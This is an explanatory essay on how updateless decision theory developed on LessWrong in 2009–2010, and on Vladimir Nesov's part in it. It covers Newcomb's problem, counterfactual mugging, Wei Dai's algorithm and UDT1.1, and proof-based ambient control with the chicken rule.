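# Vladimir Nesov's contributions to updateless decision theory, 2009–2010

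## What is updateless decision theory, and who contributed what in 2009?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice. Under most theories, an agent observes something, revises its beliefs, and picks the action that its revised beliefs favour. An agent that follows UDT keeps its original beliefs. It works out which way of responding to observations looks best under those beliefs, and responds that way even after learning which situation it is in. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, published the first version in August 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had started that February. Vladimir Nesov, another regular there, had posed the problem that UDT answers and had argued for months that an agent can decide better without updating. Later accounts tend to name Dai alone.

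Decision theorists usually start from expected utility. An agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is, and assigns probabilities to the outcomes of each action. An action's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. For example, a $10 ticket with an even chance of paying $30 makes an average profit of 0.5 × $30 − $10 = $5, so an agent that cares only about average winnings buys it.

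The agent updates on an observation by discarding the possibilities it rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the others until they again add up to 1. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. For example, "Carry an umbrella if the sky is grey, otherwise leave it at home" is a policy, while carrying the umbrella is an action.

### Newcomb's problem and three answers to it

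The definition of expected utility doesn't specify what "the probability of an outcome, given an action" means. Theorists mostly debate this using a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. Newcomb stated it in 1960 but never published it, according to Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with him. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969.

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) describes a predictor that has been right in each of a thousand earlier games. It offers you two boxes, and you may take box B alone or take both. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque. The predictor put $1,000,000 in B if it expected you to take only B, and left B empty if it expected you to take both. It has already moved on to its next game by the time you choose. Benford reports that Newcomb himself would have taken just B because he saw no sense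 in fighting a God-like being.

An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) treats its own action as evidence and picks the one it would be happiest to learn it had taken. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, taking only B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes only B.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent considers only what its action causes. Its choice cannot change the contents of B, so the probability q that the money is there is the same either way. Taking B alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for every value of q. The causal agent therefore takes both, and against a good predictor it nearly always leaves with $1,000.

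Evidential reasoning seems to go wrong in other cases. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a gene makes people more likely to chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects the throat. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers; among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing helps both groups, yet 90% of all chewers die and only 10% of non-chewers, because most chewers carry the gene. The evidential agent would consider it bad news to learn that it chews, so it doesn't chew and loses the protection. The causal agent chews. Some defenders of EDT reply with an argument they call the tickle defense, which concludes that their agent chews too, but they believe the same argument leads it to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

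Yudkowsky distinguishes the two cases by what a causal agent would commit to beforehand. If it could commit before the prediction, it would commit to taking only box B, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill that box. It would see no point in committing to avoid gum. So in Newcomb's problem, the causal agent wishes it decided differently. This makes it reflectively inconsistent, since a reflectively consistent agent would not want to replace its own way of deciding.

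Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory (TDT) to get both cases right. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) summarized it as "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement." He illustrated this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to work out 123 × 456. Someone may know exactly how both machines started without having done the multiplication. If they learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, they also know what the Venus one shows, although no signal has passed between the planets. Both displays depend on the same mathematical fact, which Yudkowsky gives its own node in the causal diagram.

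A decision is a fact of the same sort because it is the result of a computation, and an accurate predictor has in some way worked out the same result. The TDT agent supposes each possible value of that node and compares the consequences. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the node, so the agent takes only box B. The agent chews the gum because the gum gene does not depend on the node.

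### From March to August 2009

TDT agents still update on what they observe, and updating costs them money in a problem that Nesov posed. *Timeline of decision theory*, which Issa Rice began, dates Nesov's post "Counterfactual Mugging" to 19 March 2009. In the problem, Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a coin. On one result, Omega asks for $100. On the other, it pays $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over the $100.

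On 20 July Yudkowsky posted a list of decision problems that TDT could not solve, including counterfactual mugging. He had still not published TDT itself, so LessWrong's readers were guessing at what it said. He later explained that he was saving it for a PhD thesis or some other publication. He also used the underlying puzzle to test would-be AI researchers.

On 13 August, Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), in which he set out to combine ideas from the forum with a few of his own. In the comments, he asked why Yudkowsky had never mentioned that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty, which means not knowing a mathematical fact that already follows from what one knows. Yudkowsky opened his *Ingredients* post of 19 August with that question and answered it with a summary of TDT.

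### Dai's algorithm

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code S and an input string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output string Y. Dai then considers what would follow if S returned Y rather than some other string Z on input X.

Some consequences of S returning Y on input X are computational. Any program that calls S with input X receives Y, and one can trace the effect through the rest of that program's run. Other consequences are logical. A program may instead call a different routine, S′, that always gives the same output as S. The choice of Y then also determines what S′ returns, even if the two routines share no code. The link can also be partial, as with a routine that returns only the first bit of S's output.

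To get from here to the physical world, Dai treats the universe as a program with S somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program that is, so its designer gives it a list of world programs P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each can run in various ways, and a combined history E specifies one run for every program on the list. A utility function U gives each combined history a number. On receiving X, the agent proceeds as follows:

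1. It considers every output Y that it could return.
2. For each Y, a subroutine that Dai calls "mathematical intuition" examines the world programs and gives every combined history E a probability P_Y(E), on the supposition that S returns Y on input X.
3. It adds up P_Y(E)·U(E) over all combined histories.
4. It returns the Y with the largest sum.

Newcomb's problem needs one world program, which runs S twice: once inside the predictor's simulation and once when the agent really chooses. Both calls have the same input, so they return the same answer. The run ends with $1,000,000 if that answer is "only B" and $1,000 if it is "both". The agent therefore returns "only B", and the calculation doesn't require its choice to influence the past.

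The procedure never updates the weights on the world programs. The agent uses X only to identify which calls to S it is now settling. Dai uses an urn with five red and five white balls to show that this still allows ordinary learning. Before each draw, the world program calls S with the list of colours drawn so far, and S returns a probability of red. The program scores each answer by the logarithm of the probability S gave to the colour drawn, and S aims for the best average score over every possible order of the balls.

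The best first answer is 1/2. It is 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An agent that updates would give the same answers, because the input "one red ball so far" occurs only in runs that begin with red, and the answer to it affects the score only in those runs. S can therefore ignore the other runs without setting their probability to zero. Updating and UDT lead to different choices only when the answer to one input also matters in worlds where the agent receives a different input, as in counterfactual mugging, Dai's first example.

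Dai acknowledged that nobody knew how to build the mathematical intuition subroutine or how to translate a person's preferences into preferences about programs. He called the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder. The algorithm also picks one output for one input, without comparing whole policies. Dai found that an agent using it could fail to coordinate with itself across different inputs, and in February 2010 he published a fix that searches over policies.

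Yudkowsky congratulated Dai and pointed to a consequence that he called a huge bullet to bite. Suppose you wake in a red room if a coin lands tails, but if it lands heads, one copy of you wakes in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake in green ones. An agent running Dai's algorithm that wakes in a red room acts as if the chance of tails were still 50%. Yet seeing red seems to make tails almost certain, since on heads nearly every copy sees green.

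### The name and the credit

Dai's post did not use the word "updateless". The name seems to have come from Yudkowsky, who referred to Dai's "updateless" decision theory in the comments. At that stage he credited Dai with the solution. He credited the coin problem, from memory and with a question mark, to Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* had appeared in 2006.

Dai corrected him on both points. "I think I actually got the idea from Nesov," he wrote in a comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In another, he wrote that credit for the no-update solution "really belongs to Nesov", who had also come up with the problem. Dai said he had only understood Nesov and restated the solution more accessibly. He also urged Nesov to write longer posts, because "often a person almost has to have the same idea already" to follow him. Nesov replied that he had been talking about deciding without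 updating for months and had constructed counterfactual mugging to show where it applies. He saw the idea as standard expected-utility maximisation applied to a whole strategy instead of to individual actions, and did not think it was new.

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky wrote that Nesov and Dai may have solved one of TDT's open problems "with their updateless decision theory". In comments he called it "Nesov-Dai decision theory". He told Nesov that this name was a compromise, because he had at first called the theory Dai's but both Nesov and Dai seemed to think that Nesov's idea was the important one.

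Nesov himself described UDT, in the sense of choosing a whole strategy, as a rather vacuous statement, because it achieves reflective consistency more or less by definition and tells an agent little about how to find the strategy. Yudkowsky replied that Dai's version was a genuine theory because it lets the agent make the right decision on the spot, without having to fix a strategy once and for all from some privileged vantage point. Nesov said he also understood UDT to work on the spot, with each local decision made to get the best overall result given the other decisions.

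Reference works have since dropped the joint name. LessWrong's entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, last edited in January 2025, says that Dai invented the theory and first described it in the post of 13 August. This is right about the algorithm, and Dai was too modest about his own role. The world programs and the formula are his, as is the treatment of logical consequences, which he reached without having seen Yudkowsky's similar idea. He had also come close to the theory earlier. *Timeline of decision theory* lists a 2006 mailing-list message that he later called "a 2006 proto-UDT", and he recalled posting something similar in 2001. But LessWrong's entry omits the debt that Dai acknowledged under his own post, for both the problem and the decision not to update.

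Drescher had described such a case before Nesov or Dai. He explained in the thread that his book contains a version of Newcomb's problem with two simulations, in which the large box turns out to be empty and it is still rational to give up the $1,000. As in Nesov's problem, the agent reasons with the original probabilities and gives up a small sum for the sake of a larger one that it would have received if a random event had gone the other way. Drescher thought Nesov's version was better because it needs only one simulation and Omega announces how the coin fell, whereas Drescher's agent has to deduce the outcome.

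A second forerunner came up in the comments on Nesov's post only in 2013, when Carl Shulman pointed to a blog post by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran from 30 May 2007. Easwaran reported the ideas of Joshua Von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Von Korff proposed that an agent should plan all its future decisions to maximise its expected utility now, and then stick to the plan. In his example, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The god gives the traveller a gold coin only if the traveller would have given a beggar a penny. Under Von Korff's rule, the traveller pays the beggar. The example is essentially counterfactual mugging, and it appeared nearly two years before Nesov's post.

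Another participant in the August thread wrote that "Anna and I" had noticed the same decision rule about four months before Nesov posted it. They had not written it up properly, partly because they did not think it was the central insight. The rule assumes an agent that knows every mathematical truth, so it gives no guidance about an unknown digit of pi or about algorithms that refer to each other's outputs.

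## Why choose by policy instead of by updated beliefs?

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a case where following the policy an agent would choose beforehand means doing something that is a pure loss according to its updated beliefs. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega can work out what you would do on tails even if the coin lands heads, and nothing else depends on your answer.

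### Before and after the toss

Before the toss, an agent that will refuse can expect $0, because no money changes hands on either side of the coin. An agent that will pay can expect

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

After tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. This calculation differs from the one made before the toss only in that the probability of heads is now zero. An agent that updates therefore refuses, even though before the coin landed it would have preferred to be an agent that pays.

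Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. Someone who knew about the deal in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused Omega. If the coin then landed tails, even a causal decision theorist would pay $100 to avoid losing $1,000. Nesov prevents this by having you learn about the game only after the coin has landed. You will also never meet Omega again, so paying earns you nothing in later rounds.

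Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum coin would land heads in some branches of reality and tails in others, and the version of you in the heads branches would collect the $10,000. Drescher remarked that this makes paying easier to justify. Nesov's coin lands tails in practically every branch, so practically no version of you gets the money.

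The coin only has to be unpredictable to you. One commenter pointed out that Omega could foresee today how a coin will land in a thousand years and ask for the $100 now. Another added that Omega must not have used that foresight when it decided to offer the game. Otherwise it could offer only games it knew you would lose, and the 0.5 probability in the calculation would be wrong.

Nesov ends the post by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is "an example of winning", rather than by telling readers to pay. LessWrong's readers liked the slogan that rationalists should win, and he later explained that he had designed the problem to sound like the opposite of playing to win.

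One defence of paying is that if you were someone who refuses, you would regret it when the coin landed heads. Omega would apologise and explain that it would have given you $10,000, but it worked out that you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were a payer. Another commenter tested this argument by swapping the sums, so that Omega gives $100 on heads to people who would pay $10,000 on tails. On heads you would again wish you were a payer, yet before the toss the deal is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$4,950. Regret on one side of the coin therefore can't justify a policy, and the case for paying has to rest on the expected value over both sides.

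That sum matters only if you should still judge by what you knew before the toss. A commenter asked whether you should, and thought it most natural to use the information one actually has. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a similar objection to functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed as a successor to TDT. Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under the theory, they should refuse, because blackmailers mostly leave people who refuse alone. Schwarz finds this insane, since the person is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose otherwise. By the same reasoning, the $10,000 is no longer on offer after tails, and you should keep your $100.

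Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also argues that whether payers or refusers "do better" depends on how one measures success. Refusers end up $100 richer than payers among people who have just heard "tails", but payers end up $4,950 richer on average across both results of the toss.

A symmetric version of the problem, from a later LessWrong discussion, removes this ambiguity. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 however the coin falls, while one that always refuses gets nothing. This is a good argument against never paying, but it applies only partly to Nesov's problem, where an agent that pays on tails does lose money. An updating agent might also pay in the symmetric game because it treats its own choice as evidence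 of what it would have done on the other side. The game's inventor replied that the agent observes different things on the two sides, so its choices need not match.

Another argument for paying appeals to reflective consistency. An agent that expected such games would rewrite itself in advance to pay, so there is no point in building one that refuses. Recent critics accept the premise but point out that rewriting helps only with coins whose results the agent hasn't learned. In Nesov's game, you hear of the offer only after the coin has landed tails, and by then an updating agent gains nothing by becoming a payer for that coin. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch results on when agents using several versions of UDT would keep their decision procedure. Such results help to show whether an updateless agent will stay updateless, but they don't give an agent that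 already knows about the tails a reason to become updateless.

One can also try to justify paying without giving up updating. If Omega predicts you by running a perfect copy of you, you may be the copy, and your $100 would buy the real you $10,000. This argument works only if Omega's prediction involves something with your experiences, whereas Nesov requires only that Omega can compute the answer.

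### No-mega and the choice of a prior

Caspian, a commenter on Nesov's post, invented a second predictor called No-mega, which is as trustworthy as Omega. No-mega offers you no choice. It works out whether you would have paid if Omega had asked you for $100 and you had never met No-mega, and if you would have refused, it gives you $10,000.

A follow-up comment made the trade-off precise with a magic box. You choose your policy before opening the box. No-mega then comes out with probability p, and otherwise Omega comes out and plays Nesov's game.

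| Policy | If No-mega comes out | If Omega comes out | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega on tails | $0 | $4,950 on average | $4,950 × (1 − p) |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 × p |

Paying is the better policy when 4,950(1 − p) is greater than 10,000p, or when p is below 4,950/14,950 (about 0.33). The threshold is below one half because No-mega rewards every refuser it meets, while Omega rewards payers only on heads. One commenter got 9/29, about 0.31, by counting the loss on tails as $1,000.

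Nesov replied that you commit to paying "in exactly the situation I described", not to paying anyone who asks. More generally, he wrote, you can "just compute your decisions on the spot, in a reflectively consistent fashion". This answers the No-mega counterexample. An agent that chooses by policy pays or refuses depending on the number it sees on the box.

Outside the thought experiment, though, nobody writes p on a box, and a later commenter turned this into a dilemma. If the agent never updates, it should choose using the beliefs it had before it knew which predictor it would meet, but it is hard to see why those beliefs should still count once Omega has arrived. If the agent may update on Omega's arrival, it is unclear why it may not also update on the coin landing tails, and refuse.

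The $4,950 figure assumes an intermediate state of knowledge, in which the agent knows about Omega's game but not how the coin fell. The definition of UDT doesn't single out this state, but using it makes the problem small enough to solve, whereas a fully updateless agent would have to plan for every eventuality at once. Another LessWrong participant reported that Nesov had admitted he didn't know what he would do if Omega really appeared, because he couldn't say whether Omegas outnumber No-megas.

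This uncertainty matters more because not all the examples involve imaginary predictors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a card game without one that they treat as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice receives a card that is either high or low, and she may show it. If she shows low cards, not showing a card reveals that it is high. To keep a high card secret, she must therefore also hide a low card, even when showing it would help her this time. Demski and Garrabrant add that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

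Critics of full updatelessness worry that an agent that starts with a very broad prior, such as one covering every computable universe, may keep making sacrifices for universes its designers already know to be unreal. They want the agent to learn at least as much as its designers know before it stops updating. Defenders of UDT acknowledge the related drawback that someone has to supply the prior, whereas CDT and EDT can work from the agent's current beliefs (CDT also needs causal information).

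Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a compromise. At each time t, the agent follows UDT using the beliefs it would have after learning everything up to some point f(t). That point can lie well in the past, so the agent can still pay in the mugging if f(t) falls before it learned that the coin landed tails. But f(t) must grow without limit, so the agent eventually has to "face facts", and an oddity in its prior cannot make it repeat the same mistake forever.

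### What an agent can settle for its copy

A different argument against updating came up in an August 2009 exchange about what Yudkowsky called logical control, the influence your decision has on any other process that computes the same function. One commenter asked how much of your knowledge you can use in this way.

Suppose you send a perfect simulation of your mind away on a spaceship. As long as neither of you observes anything from outside, you both carry out the same computation, so the copy makes the same decisions as you, however far away it is. If a year-old message reaches both of you at the same point in your thinking, you stay synchronised and can both act on what you learn.

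Suppose you see something that the copy doesn't. Any conclusion that depends on it comes from a computation that only you are running. You can act on that conclusion, but it no longer determines what the copy does. To keep coordinating, you have to choose using only the information you both have.

The comment tentatively linked this to the mugging, where the agent must influence a world in which its observation never occurred. The comparison is imperfect, because private information can break the connection between the two agents in the spaceship example, while the connection in the mugging still holds. On heads, Omega works out how the agent would respond to hearing "tails", so its computation includes the observation the agent has made, and its prediction still matches the agent's answer. An agent that updates gives this connection no weight, because it now thinks that the world with the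 $10,000 is impossible.

One commenter in the exchange compared a theory that never updates to a giant lookup table, which lists a response to every possible input and is far too large to use. According to the commenter, a workable theory "must update what it can", or else store many partly connected states of knowledge in a single structure and base each decision only on the knowledge that belongs to it. The commenter didn't say how to build such a structure.

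### One strategy for all time, or many local decisions?

Nesov expected an agent to make each decision as it comes up, taking its other decisions into account. He had called the bare idea of choosing a whole strategy "rather vacuous". Some readers, however, took UDT to mean that an agent fixes its policy once and never changes it.

Those other decisions are made in the same way, so each has to take the rest into account. The processes making them can coordinate only through their shared algorithm and the logical dependencies between their different states of knowledge. If one process makes a mistake, the others should notice or predict it and find the best remaining plan. Nesov concluded that it hardly matters whether the decisions belong to one agent. The general problem is how any processes of this kind can cooperate.

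Choosing a policy is not enough alone to make an agent pay. After tails, an agent that compared the policies "pay on tails" and "refuse on tails" using its updated beliefs would value them at −$100 and $0, and refuse. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the general point that to act as it would ideally have precommitted to act, an agent must both select a decision rule and stop conditioning on what it has observed.

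Dai's original algorithm made only the second of these changes, and the example in his February 2010 post shows how that can go wrong. Omega copies you and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each receives $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

Copy 1 asks what its choice implies about copy 2's choice. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B. Both options then look worthless, although the copies could easily have won by choosing different options. If choosing A instead implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Both options then look equally good, so copy 1 might as well take A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so they get nothing.

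Dai's revised algorithm, UDT1.1, sets its input aside and first compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a mapping f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over all combined histories E, and M(f, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to E if the algorithm implements f. The agent finds the best f and only then looks up the output for the input it received.

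With two copies and two options, there are four mappings from copies to options. The two that give both copies the same option win nothing, and the other two win $10 for each copy. Both copies compare the mappings and break the tie in the same way, so if they favour "1 takes A, 2 takes B", copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B. Dai noted that the fix is straightforward only if all the agents share the same source code and preferences.

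Nesov doubted that the agent needs to work out the whole mapping. In June 2010 he argued that Dai was wrong to assume symmetry. Only one of the choices will happen, so a statement about what follows from A guarantees nothing about what follows from B. A copy's estimates could therefore favour one option, and the copy could decide locally while treating the other copy as part of its surroundings. Dai asked what in the algorithm would break the symmetry.

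Tyrrell McAllister tried to answer by choosing probabilities that make the original algorithm win the game. Nesov called this cheating, because McAllister had picked them to produce an answer he already knew. The mathematical intuition has to be a general procedure that computes the probabilities. Without such a procedure, Nesov's local solution remained a conjecture, while Dai's revision solved the example.

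### Does a payer care about worlds that don't exist?

This argument took place under "UDT agents as deontologists", which McAllister had posted that June. He asked what an agent could be thinking when it hands Omega the $100. It might regard all possible worlds as equally real, or believe that only one is actual but still care about the others. McAllister preferred to see it as a deontologist, someone who cares about doing the right act whatever the consequences. For this agent, the right act is the one that scores highest on a fixed function its builder gave it. It doesn't need to believe in the world where it wins $10,000, and because it has done the right thing, it has no reason to feel cheated.

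McAllister first described a UDT agent as one that always cares about possible worlds according to how probable they seemed to its builders. Nesov objected that this misread Dai's algorithm. Its probabilities apply to the ways the world programs might run, and the mathematical intuition recalculates them for each output or policy the agent considers, instead of using weights the builder fixed at the start.

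In response, McAllister added a footnote limiting his post to agents whose utility function has the form

U(E1, E2, …) = Σ pr(Pi) · ui(Ei).

Here each world program Pi has a fixed weight pr(Pi), and ui scores what happens in that world without regard to the others. Dai's theory also allows preferences that can't be split into a separate score for each world. For example, an agent might want a certain book to survive in at least one of two worlds. How much it values a copy in the first world then depends on whether the second world has one.

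Nesov also doubted that the deontological reading explained anything about UDT. He gave the example of an algorithm that adds one to any number it receives. You can say that adding one is the right thing for it to do, but you can say the same sort of thing about any other algorithm, including one that updates and keeps the $100.

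## How can an agent control an outcome that is already determined?

Dai's algorithm leaves the hardest part of a decision, working out what would follow from each choice, to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that nobody knew how to build. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Nesov described how an agent could infer these consequences using ordinary logic.

Nesov treats both the agent and its world as constant programs, which take no inputs, so their code alone fixes their outputs. The world's output is the agent's payoff, so the agent seems to have nothing left to decide. Nesov answers that the payoff depends on what the agent's own program will return, and the agent knows neither in advance. The agent settles what its program returns by deciding, and so settles the payoff too.

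### Newcomb's problem as a program

Nesov took his model of Newcomb's problem from Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it. A program called agent() returns 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both. A second program, world(), computes the winnings. Slepnev's world() runs agent() both to fill the opaque box and to pay out. In Nesov's variant, world2(), a separate program called agent2() makes the prediction:

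world2() = (1,000,000 if agent2() = 1, otherwise 0) + (1,000 if agent() = 2, otherwise 0)

The two agent programs always return the same answer, but their code may look entirely different. Someone who searches world2() for the agent finds it only in the second bracket, and may conclude that the agent controls nothing else. They would then hold the prediction fixed and compare the payoffs along one row of this table:

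| | agent() = 1 | agent() = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| agent2() = 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| agent2() = 2 | $0 | $1,000 |

The two programs always return the same answer, so only two of the four cells can occur: $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either row, but each row includes a cell that never occurs.

Nesov's third version, world3(action), replaces agent() in the second bracket with an input called "action", which the agent supplies. The payoffs are the same as before, but the notation now marks one place where the decision enters, and readers can mistake it for the only one. Nesov calls this mistake "explicit dependence bias". His remedy is to replace the input with agent() again and then infer from scratch every way the payoff depends on the decision. He calls the resulting kind of control ambient control, because the agent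 may exert it from anywhere in the world program. The theory that studies it is ambient decision theory (ADT).

A commenter asked why the agent couldn't run the world program once for each action, substituting that action wherever agent() appears. Nesov replied that in world2() this would leave agent2() unchanged, so the agent would be comparing two cells in the same row. He told another reader that the world program need not contain agent() at all, since a different program with the same output could take the place of the agent as well as the predictor.

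A LessWrong post from March 2012, *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, models a causal agent in the same framework. This agent can run other programs, but it can't prove that two programs have the same output. When a program takes too long to run, the agent assigns probabilities to its possible outputs. It therefore takes both boxes in world2(), by the usual causal argument. In Slepnev's original world(), even this agent takes one box, because both calls are to agent() itself. The two theories lead to different choices only when the predictor is a separate program.

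### Deciding by proof

An agent can't find its payoff by running the world program, because that program would run the agent, which would run the world program again, and so on forever. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, avoided the loop with an agent that searches for proofs. It has access to its own source code and the world's, and proceeds as follows:

1. It searches through all proofs up to a fixed length.
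2. It collects every proved statement of the form "if agent() = X, then world() = Y".
3. When it reaches the limit, it picks the statement with the largest Y and returns the X in that statement.

Nesov calls such statements moral arguments, because proving them justifies an action. They have short proofs in world2(). If agent() = 1, then agent2() = 1 as well, so the first bracket is 1,000,000, the second is 0, and the payoff is $1,000,000. If agent() = 2, the first bracket is 0, the second is 1,000, and the payoff is $1,000. The agent therefore returns 1.

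One of these two suppositions is always false. In the agent's logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. An agent that returns 1 never returns 2, so every statement that begins "if agent() = 2" is true, whether the statement ends with $1,000, $5 or a billion dollars. Logicians call such statements vacuously true.

The statement about the action the agent takes is not vacuous, because taking that action makes the "if" part true. The "then" part must therefore be true as well, so the agent receives the payoff stated in its best moral argument.

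The statements about other actions are useful because the agent can't tell which ones are vacuous, and it normally finds only one payoff for each action. Suppose it proved both that returning 2 leads to $1,000 and that returning 2 leads to $2,000. A program has only one output, so this would prove that the agent doesn't return 2. Anything follows from a contradiction, so with a little more searching the agent could also prove that returning 2 leads to a billion dollars. It would then return 2, making its earlier conclusion that it doesn't return 2 false. This can't happen if the agent's axioms are sound, because sound axioms prove only truths.

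Each action therefore appears to the agent to lead to one coherent world, although only one of these worlds is possible. Nesov concludes that a decision problem needs to define only the actual world and its value, because the agent's proofs supply the counterfactual worlds and their values.

This conclusion covers worlds in which the agent acts differently, but it doesn't remove the need to consider worlds in which a coin lands differently. In this model, an agent pays in counterfactual mugging only if the definition of its payoff includes what happens on heads. Slepnev also warned that his method explains only counterfactuals about oneself, and that an agent would "fail miserably" if it reasoned about another agent the same way.

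Because agent() has no inputs, Nesov proposed in the comments on his post that it return a program instead of a single action. The program takes observations as inputs and selects actions, so the agent can still respond to what it observes. Nesov described this as "unconditionally making a single conditional choice", which amounts to choosing a policy.

### What if the agent predicts itself?

A commenter on Slepnev's post showed that an agent can go wrong even if everything it believes is true. In the example, the agent gets $1,000 for returning 1 and $5 for returning anything else. A faulty subroutine outputs that 1 leads to $1 and 2 leads to $5, so the agent returns 2 and gets $5. Both statements are true, the first one vacuously because the agent didn't return 1. Requiring Dai's mathematical intuition to produce only true statements therefore isn't enough to keep it from misleading an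 agent.

Slepnev's agent accepts only what it can prove, but this doesn't entirely remove the danger. If the agent proves that it will return 2, it can also prove that returning 1 leads to any sum. If it then keeps searching and finds a proof that returning 1 leads to a billion dollars, it returns 1, contradicting its earlier proof. Will Sawin, who commented on Nesov's post, concluded that an agent with sound axioms can't prove what it will do while it still has time to extend the proof.

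An agent that stops too early has no such protection. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) describes an agent that happens to prove "if I return 1, I get $0" and "if I return 2, I get $1,000" before anything else, so it returns 2 and takes both boxes. The first statement is then vacuously true, because the agent didn't return 1. The agent has lost nearly $1,000,000 without proving anything false.

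One reply is that the agent will decide before it can predict itself. A program that halts always has a provable output, because a record of every step of its run can serve as a proof. Writing out that record for a decision takes at least as long as making the decision, so an agent with a suitable search limit won't reach that proof in time. But a shorter proof might exist, and a limit that is too low would also exclude the proofs the agent needs. The world program doesn't specify what the limit should be.

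Nesov's later solution was to have the agent check, before comparing payoffs, whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. Nesov calls this a diagonal step, after the standard argument that no program can predict whether every program will halt, because a program could consult the predictor about itself and then do the opposite. LessWrong readers also knew it as the chicken rule. Nesov said he had worked it out explicitly in April 2011.

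In December 2011 Slepnev published a proof that an agent with this rule solves Newcomb's problem. He credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself. The agent in the proof has an oracle, an imaginary device that reports in one step whether a formal system can prove a given statement. The world's code is enough to prove that returning 1, which means taking one box, leads to $1,000,000 and that returning 2 leads to $1,000. If the system could also prove that returning 1 leads to $0, the two statements about 1 would together prove that the agent doesn't return 1. Under the rule, the agent would then return 1, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore proves only one payoff for each action, and the agent takes one box because that payoff is higher.

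Nesov also gave a version without an oracle. Let L be the length of the longest proof the agent needs to decide correctly. If the agent could find a misleading proof of length L or less, it could combine it with the correct one to rule out an action in only a few steps more than 2L. The agent therefore checks all proofs up to that length and applies the rule to any that predict its action. If its axioms are sound, no misleading proof of length L or less can exist.

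This version requires knowing L. A commenter objected that the number of steps to check is part of the agent's code, so increasing it might also make the proofs about the agent longer. Nesov agreed that it might and said that L must still be an upper bound after the change. Newcomb's problem avoids the difficulty because the correct proofs don't depend on how the agent works.

An agent with sound axioms never has to act on the rule, because it never finds a proof that it won't do something. But if its axioms are unsound, it might do something terrible merely because it had "proved" that it wouldn't.

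### Preference as a definition

On 7 October 2010 Nesov posted a sequel about the notion of preference in ambient control. It starts from a standard formal theory, such as arithmetic or set theory, and adds the symbols A, for the action the agent actually takes, and U, for the utility it actually gets. One set of axioms defines A and thereby describes the agent. Another defines U, and Nesov calls this definition the agent's preference. The two sets generally don't refer to each other, so the agent has to connect them by proving moral arguments of the form "if A = X, then U = Y".

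In Newcomb's problem, the axioms for A would describe agent() and those for U would describe world2(). Preference in this sense defines only a single quantity, so the agent has to work out how good each action would be.

Nesov calls the answer a "utility function". A function F qualifies if the agent can prove that F(A) = U and, for each possible action X, that F(X) equals some particular value. The second condition rules out a function that returns U for every input, which would satisfy F(A) = U but be useless to an agent that doesn't know the value of U.

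Only one function over the possible actions can qualify, as long as the agent can't rule out any of those actions. Suppose F and G both qualify, and let X be any possible action. Since U = F(A) and U = G(A), if A = X, then U = F(X) and U = G(X). If F(X) and G(X) were different, the agent could prove that A is not X. So F and G must agree on every possible action.

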